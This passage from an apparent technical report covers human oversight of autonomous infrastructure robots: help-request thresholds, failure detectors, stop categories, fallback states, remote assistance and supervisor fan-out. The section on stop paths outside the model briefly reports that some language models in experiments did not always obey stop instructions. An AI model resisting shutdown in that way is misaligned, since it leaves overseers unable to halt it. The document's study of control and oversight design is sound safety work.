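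The number of past cases also limits how strict the target can be. With $N$ cases, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, which is about 0.25% for 400 cases. The 0.05% target in the valve example would require at least 1,999 labelled cases. With fewer, no cutoff is strict enough, so the robot has to ask every time.

### Words or hands

Ren and colleagues' robot can only ask a person to choose a plan. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) added a more demanding request for when the robot cannot do the task. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then gives each description a probability, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only one movement passes the conformal cutoff, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none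 of the above" passes, it asks a person to guide the arm by hand.

The checking model was overconfident at first. When the instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", it favoured the right-hand hole if every proposed movement led there, and did not account for the possibility that the user was left-handed. Its probabilities improved when it listed what the user might mean before judging the movements. Prompting it to reason step by step caused a different problem, as the robot then asked for clarification nearly every time.

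Human input was needed for 6% of the cup-placing task and 5% of the block-insertion task. When a person watched and stepped in at will, the shares were 10% and 6%, not counting the time spent watching. When the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its model disagreed, they were 16% and 26%. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single time step, which favours a robot that asks in words.

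*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts how far a robot's next movement will be from an expert's and asks for help when that distance exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers ran whole tasks at many values, discarded those that led to too many failures, and kept the one that led to the fewest requests. The robot met its success target in 11 of 12 simulated settings, but some targets were as low as 35%, and it asked for help at 14–66% of decision points.

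In one set of tests, asking an expert at 49% of decision points raised average success from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the benefit came from choosing when to ask. The expert was another trained model. A person who had to answer that often would practically be operating the robot remotely.

### Failure detectors and their error rates

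A vision-language-action model outputs movements rather than a list of options, so many researchers monitor it with a failure detector instead. The detector continuously scores how likely the attempt is to fail, and the robot stops or asks a person when the score passes a threshold.

SAFE computes this score from the model's internal features. It reports that these features fall in the same region during failures on quite different tasks. In simulation, a failed attempt scored higher than a successful one about 81% of the time on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones, compared with 50% for guessing. SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026), a later detector, both set their thresholds using only successful attempts, which limits false alarms but not missed failures.

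Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit both in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained their detector on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, since later images mostly show what a completed failure looks like. They also compared ordinary conformal calibration with a joint method that sets one target for false alarms and another for failures caught in time. The table shows the results on simulated tabletop tasks with a false-alarm target of 20%.

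| Calibration | Tasks | False alarms | Failures caught in time | Missed or caught late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Familiar | 19% | 73% | 27% |
| Ordinary | New | 37% | 62% | 38% |
| Joint | Familiar | 10% | 58% | 42% |
| Joint | New | 16% | 37% | 63% |

The joint method also required the detector to catch at least 35% of failures in time. It set no threshold in half of the 14 test runs, so its figures cover only the other seven. This outcome is useful because it shows the operator before deployment that the detector cannot meet the targets. The method's drawback is that the detector misses more failures.

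Results on a real arm were much weaker. On a task it had not seen, the detector caught 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms would catch at most about 20%.

How often an alarm is real also depends on how often the robot fails:

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{f\,T}{f\,T + (1-f)\,F}$$

Here $f$ is the robot's failure rate, $T$ is the share of failures the detector catches, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate. In the simulated tests, more than half of the attempts failed, so most alarms were real. If a robot fails 1% of the time, only one alarm in 60 is real at the ordinary values of $T$ and $F$ for new tasks.

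Those alarms may still be worth answering. In 1,000 attempts, they would interrupt a person about 375 times, at a cost of some 9,400 euros, and catch six errors that would have cost 300,000 euros. This assumes the person examines the sixtieth alarm as carefully as the first.

### Why the guarantee weakens in a crisis

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. In Podolinsky and colleagues' tests, false alarms rose from 19% to 37% when the tasks were new but the kind of simulation was the same, and a flood or fire changes much more than the task.

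In the valve example, 3 of the 20 places in the ranking lie above the cutoff, which gives the 15% error rate. If murky water makes the images harder to interpret, the right valve might fall below the cutoff in 8 of 20 cases, raising the error rate to 40%. The robot would still use 0.30 because nobody has labelled any cases from the flood yet.

Including storms in the calibration cases solves only part of the problem, because the guarantee applies to the average over all jobs. If a robot does 1,000 jobs a year, 20 of them in storms, a 95% target allows 50 errors. The robot could get every storm job wrong and still meet the target.

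Ren and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the person answering correctly, and an engineer dealing with several emergencies is less likely to do so. Changes to the robot cause problems too. Liu and colleagues' robot stores the expert's corrections and reuses them, which changes its behaviour, so the researchers had to recalibrate on fresh cases after each update.

A site can limit the damage by recording conditions such as visibility, water depth and lighting when it calibrates the robot's threshold. When a sensor reading falls outside the recorded range, the robot stops relying on the threshold and asks a person before every action that changes something. Asking slows the robot when time is short, but a threshold calibrated in dry weather can't be relied on in a flood. Drills with smoke or standing water can widen the recorded range, though they will never include every kind of crisis.

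### Silent failure

In a silent failure, the robot is wrong but shows no doubt, so nothing triggers a request for help. Here is how one could happen at the waterworks:

1. During repairs, a contractor hangs the tag for valve 14 on valve 15 by mistake. Valve 14 feeds a lawn sprinkler and valve 15 feeds a dialysis clinic.
2. An engineer tells the robot to close valve 14.
3. The camera gets a sharp image of the tag, and the model gives a probability of 99.99% to turning that wheel. The estimated chance of error is 0.01%, below the 0.05% threshold, and the conformal set contains one action.
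4. The authorisation layer looks up valve 14, finds the sprinkler and allows the request.
5. The arm moves smoothly and the images look like those in its training data, so the failure detector raises no alarm.
6. The safety filter finds no risk of collision.
7. The robot closes the valve, and the clinic loses its water.

The robot passed every check because the checks either relied on the same wrong tag or tested something else. Requiring approval might not have helped, because the engineer would have seen the same tag. An independent source of information would have exposed the mistake. If the site's survey puts valve 14 six metres from the robot, the mismatch is a reason to ask a person, even if the model's confidence is high. After the closure, a flow meter on the sprinkler pipe would show that water was still flowing, perhaps soon enough to reopen the valve.

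*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar blind spot in its detector, which needs no examples of failure. The detector raises an alarm when the model's internal features look unlike its training data or when successive plans contradict each other. It can therefore miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the features look normal and the plans are consistent. The researchers give no formal guarantee and advise against relying on the detector alone near people.

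Confident mistakes of this kind may be common. In Podolinsky and colleagues' largest simulated test, acting on the wrong object was the most frequent type of failure, at 37%. Or's broader definition of silent failure also includes actions that turned out well but were based on evidence that was too weak, such as closing the right valve based on an unreadable tag. This definition is useful for a site reviewing its logs, because lucky guesses show where the next accident could happen.

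### What a useful request contains

A request such as "Low confidence. Continue?" leaves the person to find out everything else. Suppose a pipe has burst in a pump hall and the robot cannot turn the nearest valve. A better request would contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The scene | Live pictures from the robot and from a fixed camera. The water is 3 centimetres deep and rising. |
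| What the robot tried | It turned the wheel of valve 17 twice. Both times the wheel stuck at the permitted force. |
| The options | A: allow more force, which may break the stem. B: close valve 16, which cuts off two streets. C: back away and wait for a crew. D: something else. |
| The time left | Water will reach the electrical cabinet in about 9 minutes. Closing valve 16 takes 3, so the robot needs an answer within 6. |
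| If nobody answers | After 2 minutes the request also goes to the duty manager. After 6 the robot backs away and leaves the valves as they are. |

The list of attempts keeps the person from suggesting something that has already failed. The request can also include the detector's guess at what went wrong, provided it is labeled as a guess. Podolinsky and colleagues' detector placed the true type of failure among its top three guesses 56–60% of the time on new simulated tasks, compared with 43% for random guesses.

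The robot should explain the consequences of each option and let the person reject them all. If the person has to guide the arm by hand, the request should make that clear, because someone answering by phone cannot do it. A choice that cuts off two streets may need someone with more authority than the engineer on shift.

Clear requests also let the robot ask more often. If an engineer can answer in six minutes instead of fifteen, the cost of asking falls from 25 euros to 10, and the asking threshold in the first example falls from 0.05% to 0.02%.

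The person also needs to know what the robot will do if they don't answer. If it went ahead with option B after six minutes, it would be giving the person six minutes to veto the action instead of asking for approval. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A manager may decide in advance that this is right for a particular valve. Otherwise, the robot should treat no answer as no approval and do only what it was already allowed to do.

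## Stopping a robot and handing over control

If nobody answers the robot in the pump hall, it backs away and leaves the valves alone. If the engineer answers, they may want to stop the robot or guide its arm themselves. Both take time, during which the robot may keep moving and the water keeps rising.

### The takeover time budget

An intervention has six steps:

1. Detect: a sensor or a person notices that something is wrong.
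2. Alert: a warning reaches the supervisor.
3. Understand: the supervisor works out what is happening.
4. Decide: the supervisor chooses a response.
5. Send: the command travels back to the robot.
6. Act: the robot carries out the command, for example by braking to a standstill.

Most measurements of how long people take to assume control come from cars that drive themselves until they ask the person inside to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and results from real cars could differ substantially from those in driving simulators.

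A driver can take the wheel before understanding what is happening on the road. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government report, distinguishes perceiving the surroundings, comprehending the situation and projecting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor might see a person beside the road, recognise that the person is a worker repairing a pipe, and expect the worker to step back into the vehicle's path. The report gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds. For ships, *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites studies that suggest 20 seconds or more, but these studies assume the person is already in the control room.

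Remote supervisors probably need longer to take over than people on board. In a doctoral thesis, Mutzenich (2022) expects that remote supervisors will inevitably be less aware of the situation than an operator in the vehicle. In their review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) found that remote operators are less able to intervene in time.

Data links are much faster. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compared figures from US self-driving vehicle companies. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the longest worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds.

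Suppose an inspection vehicle is driving along a dam's access road at 5 metres per second when it detects an object it cannot identify. It keeps going until a supervisor tells it to stop, then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. The table combines the time the supervisor takes to understand the situation and to decide, because the studies timed the whole human response.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Basis |
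|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | Assumed: one or three checks at ten per second |
| Alert | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | Company figures for one-way delay |
| Understand and decide | 3 s | 20 s | UK report |
| Send | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | Company figures for one-way delay |
| Act (brake) | 2 s | 2 s | Calculated from speed and braking |
| Total time | 5.3 s | 23.3 s | |
| Distance travelled | 21.5 m | 111.5 m | |

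If the vehicle brakes by itself as soon as it detects the object, it stops within 5.5 to 6.5 metres. Halving the network delays would save only 0.5 metres in the fast case and 2.5 metres in the slow one, because the human response accounts for over 90% of the time before braking starts.

The same figures show how far ahead the vehicle must detect a problem to hand over while moving. If its sensors reach 50 metres and it needs 5 metres to brake, it can travel 45 metres, or 9 seconds, before it must start braking. Detection and transmission can use up 1.3 of those seconds, which leaves the supervisor 7.7. Some supervisors would not respond in time, so the vehicle has to start braking if it has no answer by then.

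Industrial processes also continue while the supervisor decides. A pipe leaking 50 litres a second loses 165 litres before a command arrives in the fast case and 1,065 litres in the slow case.

### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens | Suits | Poor choice for |
|---|---|---|---|
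| 0 | The power to the motors goes off at once. | A slow wheeled robot, or a machine whose controller has failed | A drone in flight, or a legged robot on stairs |
| 1 | The motors brake under control, and the power goes off once the machine stands still. | A road vehicle, or most fixed robot arms | A boat in a current |
| 2 | The motors brake under control and keep their power. | A hovering drone, or an arm holding a load | A robot that someone is about to repair |

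An immediate power cut depends on the fewest parts, but the machine then coasts or relies on mechanical brakes. A moving arm can leave its planned path as the brakes grip, which could be dangerous next to a conductor. A controlled stop keeps the arm on its path as long as the controller works. Engineers can protect against a faulty controller with a timer that cuts the power if the arm has not stopped within, say, half a second.

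The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. Someone who presses the button may be about to free a trapped colleague, and a motor that still has power could start moving again. A category 2 stop leaves the robot powered, so a separate monitor should cut the power if the robot moves.

The standard is for industrial machinery, so its categories apply to drones and boats only by analogy. A drone that loses power 20 metres up hits the ground about two seconds later at about 20 metres per second. An operator may still want the option to cut power over an empty field if a drone has stopped responding and is heading towards a town.

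### Safe fallback states

Each robot needs a safe fallback state, a condition to go to when it may not or cannot continue. For a slow wheeled robot, this can be as simple as parking clear of walkways. Other robots need more planning:

| Robot | Danger of simply stopping | Safe fallback state | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in flight | It falls without power, and hovering drains the battery. | Landed at a surveyed site, after hovering clear of conductors if there is time | Landed on the nearest ground marked as empty |
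| Vessel in a current | It drifts. At 1.5 m/s it covers 90 metres a minute. | Moored, or held in position by its engines until a berth is free | Anchored away from charted cables |
| Arm on a live line | It may stay too close to the conductor or drop a part. | Backed away along the path it came by, with any loose part secured | Held still under power, with its grip closed |
| Vehicle at a junction | It blocks other traffic, including ambulances. | Parked at the roadside beyond the junction | Stopped with its hazard lights on, with a recovery crew on its way |

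Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes a fallback for driverless trucks that avoids this problem. If no remote specialist answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

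Moving to a fallback state can also cause harm. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman describes how a robotaxi from the company Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and then started to pull over with the person trapped underneath. The car had alerted its operations centre but had misdiagnosed the crash, so it moved without waiting for a reply. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a detected collision, with or without an operator's confirmation. This clears the road for other traffic, but it is safe only if the car can detect that nobody is underneath.

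After a car has any contact with a person, staying still is the better default, even in a traffic lane, unless the car is in immediate danger. Operators need several fallback states, and rules for choosing among them that account for what has just happened.

### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 asks for

A supervisor can take over only if the robot's design allows it. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), sets out what such a design involves. The document is mainly guidance and applies to all kinds of AI systems.

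TS 8200 sets two basic conditions. The system must show its state to the controller, who may be a person or another external agent, and it must accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A robot that obeys commands but sends no picture or readings fails the first condition, and one that ignores a stop command fails the second.

Designers are supposed to identify the states in advance. Each state should have a clear meaning, last long enough to be tested, and be observable through logs or other technical means. The waterworks robot might have states for driving, gripping a wheel, turning it, backing away and being parked. ISO/IEC acknowledges that designers of deep learning systems can never list every state, because they cannot determine all the model's possible outputs beforehand.

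The specification defines a safe state as one that involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control and does not lead to either. It counts uncertain states as unsafe, so a robot that cannot detect whether its gripper is holding a valve should not classify itself as safely parked. It also defines an out-of-control state, in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. The causes it lists include interrupted communication, defects and security problems.

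Transfer of control means that one controller releases a set of controls and another takes them over. Here is how a transfer could work at the waterworks:

1. The robot holds still and displays its position, grip force and how far it has turned the wheel.
2. The engineer requests the arm controls and leaves the wheels locked.
3. The control software checks the engineer's credentials and the quality of the link.
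4. The engineer confirms, the software releases the arm, and both sides log the time.
5. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the software keeps control and the robot stays where it is.

Confirming the handover prevents each side from believing the other is in charge. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a person can intervene only if they both understand the problem and have actual control. An engineer operating a robot remotely needs a live picture to understand the problem and a working joystick to control the robot.

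Under TS 8200, designers should reduce the uncertainty that can arise on both sides of a transfer. The engineer may not know why the robot stopped. When the engineer hands control back, the robot may have no record that the valve is now half closed, so it should measure the valve again before it continues, instead of resuming its old plan.

TS 8200 also covers the resources a transfer uses, including time and energy, and it asks organisations to verify that control works. Useful tests for a robot include stopping it in every state, with its heaviest load, with the link cut and with the model's computer switched off. Engineers should record the longest stopping time as well as the average. To show with 95% confidence that a stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 successful stops in a row.

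Sharma and Pursiainen conclude from TS 8200 and the functional-safety report TR 5469 that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

### A stop path outside the model

Telling a robot run by a vision-language-action model to stop is simple but a poor safeguard, because the model may process the instruction only when it makes its next plan. If the plan covers two seconds and the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, it can travel a metre before the instruction has any effect. Even then, the model is likely but not certain to stop the robot, and it may be the component that has failed. In experiments, some language models have not always obeyed instructions to stop.

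TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI functions and one that provides control. In a robot, the stop signal should therefore go from the button to the motors through a safety relay or a small conventional controller. The model's computer can receive a copy of the signal but should have no way to block it. This also makes it easier to provide the stop function that EU law requires of high-risk AI systems.

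A relay is enough to cut a robot's power, but making the robot hover or back away takes software. In the Simplex architecture, a simple backup controller can carry out these maneuvers and can also take over when the model crashes. The model's computer sends the backup controller a signal several times a second, and if the signals stop, the backup controller brings the robot to its fallback state.

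A simple controller cannot reach some fallback states. To pull over in traffic, a car must find a free space and recognise cyclists, which usually requires learned models. If the main system fails, a separate controller can still brake in the lane, which is less safe than parking but does not depend on the failed system. Parking is easier for a robot on a fenced site because engineers can survey its parking places and routes beforehand.

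After a stop, the software must delete the rest of the model's plan, or the robot could complete the old movement when power returns. Releasing the stop button should not restart the robot; a person should have to give a separate command after checking that the area is clear.

### When the communication link fails

A remote supervisor also needs a working link to the robot. When the link fails, nobody can direct the robot remotely, so its operators must decide beforehand whether it will continue, hold its position or withdraw.

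| Choice | When it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The remaining work needs no approval, and the robot can avoid hazards by itself. | A drone finishes photographing a tower. |
| Hold | The robot is in a stable place, and contact may soon return. | A wheeled robot waits beside a valve. |
| Withdraw | Staying becomes more dangerous or gets in people's way. | An arm backs away from a live line. |

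Operators can combine these choices. A drone can hover for a while in case contact returns and then fly back, as long as it leaves in time:

$$t_{\text{hold}} = t_{\text{battery}} - t_{\text{return}} - t_{\text{reserve}}$$

With 12 minutes of battery left, a 4-minute flight back and a 3-minute reserve, the drone can wait 5 minutes. If a headwind doubles the flight time, the drone can wait only 1 minute.

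The self-driving companies that answered the senator's questions have made similar choices. Motional wrote in its letter that if a vehicle loses contact while a person is assisting it, the vehicle moves to or stays in a safe position and comes to a controlled stop. Waymo says its cars can keep driving safely until they find a suitable place to pull over.

The link to a remote operator can fail during another emergency, when it is especially needed. Fabricius, Sjöblom and Nilsson staged an exercise on an uncrewed river ferry in which a person fell overboard, a fire broke out, passengers had to evacuate and the ferry lost contact with the shore. Professional rescue services took part, while the remote operator and passengers were simulated. The researchers found problems with coordination, communication, awareness of the situation and physical access. A passenger vessel's fallback state therefore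 has to be somewhere that rescuers can reach, since stopping in the middle of the river may be safe for the ferry but not for people escaping a fire.

### Commands the robot should not trust

A working link can also carry false commands. Each command should identify its sender and intended robot, and include a sequence number, an expiry time and a digital signature. The signature lets the robot detect forgery or tampering, and the sequence number lets it reject a recorded command that an attacker resends.

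The expiry time guards against ordinary delays as well as attacks. If a robot is moving at 5 metres per second, a command to steer left that arrives two seconds late takes effect 10 metres past the intended place. May Mobility's letter describes a system in which both ends of the connection verify each other's identity and the vehicle does not carry out expired or unauthorised commands. Waymo also limits each assistant's account to the tasks that person is certified to do.

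Stopping and starting a robot need different levels of protection. A wrong start command can injure someone, so starting a robot should require strong proof of identity. If a remote stop requires a login, an expired password could block it in an emergency. But if anyone on the network can send a stop, an attacker can shut down the site. One solution is to leave the physical emergency button on site without a login and have the control room sign its stop commands automatically with a key stored in its equipment.

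Authentication does not prevent jamming. An attacker who blocks the radio signal can choose when to trigger the fallback, for example while the robot is holding a valve halfway closed. Engineers should check that withdrawing would be acceptable at every stage of the task. Where it would not, the robot should first complete the current step, provided that it has permission and needs no further instructions.

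### Remote driving and remote advice

In remote assistance, a person advises the robot from a distance while its computer stays in charge. In remote driving, Koopman explains, the person performs the driving task and takes primary responsibility for safety.

| | Remote driving | Remote advice |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls movement | The person | The machine |
| Effect of delay | Every correction comes late. | The machine waits, so delay mainly costs time. |
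| If the link fails | The machine must stop or take over at once. | The machine continues or goes to its fallback state. |
| Typical error | A late or wrong movement | A wrong answer that the machine cannot check |
| Responsibility | Mainly the driver | Assigned to the machine by its makers, which Koopman disputes |

Delay limits how fast a car can safely be driven remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that as little as 300 milliseconds of delay can make remote driving dangerous. At Motional, which does not drive its cars remotely, information takes an average of 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant and 80 to return. With this 0.38-second round trip, a remotely driven car would travel 5.3 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, or 1.7 metres at 10 miles an hour, before a correction could take effect, not counting the driver's reaction time.

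Tesla uses direct control only as a last resort, according to its letter. An operator can take over when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10. This lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. It is a sensible model for infrastructure robots too. If a robot has stopped in front of a substation gate, an operator watching its cameras can slowly move it out of the way.

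Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the other approach. Waymo's assistants answer specific questions from the cars, which can accept or reject the answers. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from those abroad. The company says in its letter that advice arrives on average "a matter of seconds" after a request, and that the car resolves most questions itself before an assistant replies.

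The companies present the machine's ability to reject advice as a safeguard. It works when the advice conflicts with something the machine can detect, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. It is much weaker when the advice concerns something the machine cannot judge for itself. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

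The car cannot use its sensor data to settle such a question if it has already found them ambiguous. A second assistant, or a rule that the car waits whenever it has detected a possible school bus, would have provided an independent check. The waterworks robot could check an engineer's answer about a valve against the site survey.

Koopman argues that what matters is whether a remote person's decision can hurt someone, not whether that person can steer the car. Remote assistants may decide whether a shape in the road is a pedestrian or whether a car can move after a crash. If they bear no responsibility because the computer is officially driving, he fears that companies will have little reason to train them well. He would hold the manufacturer responsible whenever the computer is driving, even when the computer accepts bad advice. When the computer cannot cope, he would have it hand over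 full control to a qualified driver.

This rule is clear, but a full handover takes time, and a remote driver may lack the view or connection needed to drive safely. For a robot that can wait safely, advice is usually the better choice if its operators treat each answer as a safety decision and record who gave it. In Austin, a log of who was in control would list only the car, although the car moved because of a person's answer. Aurora already links each recorded session to the individual specialist.

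## How many robots one person can supervise, and how well

A human supervisor, like a brake, can be rated by how fast they respond and how often they fail, and both measures usually get worse as the number of robots grows. A waterworks that relies on an engineer to approve valve closures needs to know how many robots that engineer can supervise before decisions come too late or get too little thought.

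### What counts as effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so even an attentive supervisor does not provide effective oversight if they could not prevent any harm.

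Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which the table lists from the least to the most demanding.

| Form | What the person does | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits | The engineer guides the arm after the robot gives up on a stuck wheel. |
| Error detection | Notices wrong behaviour and decides whether to override it | The engineer sees that the robot is about to turn the wrong wheel and stops it. |
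| Joint performance (synergy) | Overrides the machine when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right | The engineer and robot together make fewer wrong decisions than either would alone. |

It is hard for a robot and a human reviewer together to outperform the robot alone, because reviewers also reject good proposals. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 proposals, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors lets 80 through. If the reviewer also rejects 1% of the 9,800 good proposals, that adds 98 wrong decisions, for a total of 178, slightly fewer than the robot's 200. If the reviewer rejects 2% of the good proposals, the total is 276, more than the robot would make alone.

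A supervisor can catch an error only if the relevant information reaches them, they notice it and they interpret it correctly. To correct the error, they also need the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that will still work in time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. For example, an engineer might see a robot flooding a basement but be unable to stop it from their account.

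They also divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight happens during a job, such as when a supervisor stops a robot at the wrong valve. Systemic oversight covers many jobs, such as when a developer finds from a month of logs that the robot misreads wet tags and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. For example, a safety officer might suspend the robot's permission to turn valves until the developer has fixed the fault. Systemic and compliance oversight matter most where a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

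One person can have roles in several layers, and several people can share a layer. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Two supervisors who share twenty robots face the same risk unless each robot is assigned to one of them.

### Why supervisors miss things

Supervisors of reliable robots spend most of their time watching normal operation. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cites earlier experiments showing that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline in attention vigilance loss. If ten robots each do 20 jobs per eight-hour shift and one job in 1,000 goes wrong, the supervisor sees an error about once every five shifts, or 40 hours of watching.

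Alarms can reduce how much supervisors have to watch, but supervisors may then rely on them too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other information. Employers can make it worse with productivity targets, which Gaube and colleagues note may reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A utility that ranks its supervisors by answers per hour will probably get faster approvals but catch fewer errors. Explanations from the AI system do not reliably solve the problem, because the supervisor may still not understand what the system is doing.

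Supervisors can also lose track of what their robots are doing because they have too much to do or are bored. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. A drone in trouble might wait because the person was busy with another drone or had not noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. Accounting for all the waiting lowered the estimate of how many drones one person could handle by up to 67%. In a highly automated version, where people stepped in only for exceptions, accounting for unnoticed problems alone still lowered the estimate by 36%.

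Bainbridge also described how automation erodes the skills that a takeover requires. The machine does the routine work that kept people in practice and leaves them the cases it cannot handle. Suppose ten technicians together close valves by hand 500 times a year, or 50 times each. If robots take over 95% of the work, each technician closes a valve two or three times a year, and those are the stuck or flooded ones. A site can reserve some ordinary jobs for people to keep them in practice, but it then uses its robots less.

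Changes in the number of robots can also affect a supervisor. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues ran two online experiments with 34 people in total. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

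When the number of drones changed by two or four between clips, accuracy followed no clear pattern, but workload tended to stay high after a decrease, as if people were still recovering from the larger group. When the number changed by eight, accuracy fell after every increase and rose after every decrease. Some participants described panic when many drones suddenly appeared.

These results are modest because the participants were members of the public watching short clips, and in practice software can usually report a missing drone. The results still suggest that a supervisor going off shift should hand over robots a few at a time.

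### The fan-out formula

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can control at once. The usual formula divides the time a robot can be left alone, called neglect time ($NT$), by the time each interaction takes ($IT$), and adds one for the robot receiving attention:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If an inspection robot can work for 30 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one person can supervise 30 / 2 + 1 = 16 such robots. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other 15 work.

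Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), found that their estimates of neglect time were too high. They had measured how long a simulated robot could run before it got stuck, but users often stepped in earlier because they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot. Interaction time includes deciding which robot needs help next, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer as the number of robots grows, so interaction time does too.

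Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time ($WT$) to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each robot in the example waits one minute behind others and two more minutes before anyone notices its problem, the number one person can supervise falls from 16 to 7, since 30 / (2 + 3) + 1 = 7. Cummings and Mitchell regard even this figure as an upper limit. They also cite studies in which people performed much worse when busy more than 70% of the time, so a site should leave its supervisors some slack.

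*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that includes both what a robot can do and what its supervisor believes it can do. It found that the two most common formulas overestimated fan-out. The wider the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's real ability, the further the actual number of robots fell below the limit. In the example, a supervisor who checks each robot every 10 minutes, although it could work for 30, can handle only 10 / 2 + 1 = 6 robots. Better robots alone won't raise that number, because the supervisor also needs evidence, such as a record of past jobs, that the robots can safely be left for longer.

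An operator's average workload also does not show how often several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated, from tests of a single arm, how busy one operator would be with ten robot arms learning hand tasks. The average ranged from 8.5% of the operator's time for one task to 30.8% for a task with test tubes. If the ten test-tube robots needed help independently, two or more would need it at once only about 4% of the time. But a shared cause, such as a lighting failure, could make all ten need help at once, and the 30.8% average does not show how long they would then wait.

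### One commander and about ninety robots

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise a large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Drones and small wheeled vehicles searched a mock town for tags that stood for people, explosives and other targets. One commander directed them through a virtual-reality headset, without seeing them directly. The main days involved 81 to 93 physical robots, often with 30 or more simulated ones.

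The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload.

| Period or person | Estimates | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded shifts | 12,181 | 377 (3.1%) |
| First commander | 6,712 | 114 (1.7%) |
| Second commander | 5,469 | 263 (4.8%) |
| 16 November, 35 minutes with visitors watching | 432 | 70 (16.2%) |
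| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 (4.7%) |

Under the fan-out formula, one person could attend to 90 robots individually only if each could run alone for 89 times as long as an interaction. Even with 20-second interactions, that is about 30 minutes, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20.

The commander avoided this limit by directing groups of robots. The opening plan on 16 November had eight tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building, and software assigned robots to each. Under the formula, one person can supervise eight tasks if each runs alone for only seven times as long as an interaction takes. Robots also swapped places on their own when batteries ran low, and many dealt with blocked routes without help.

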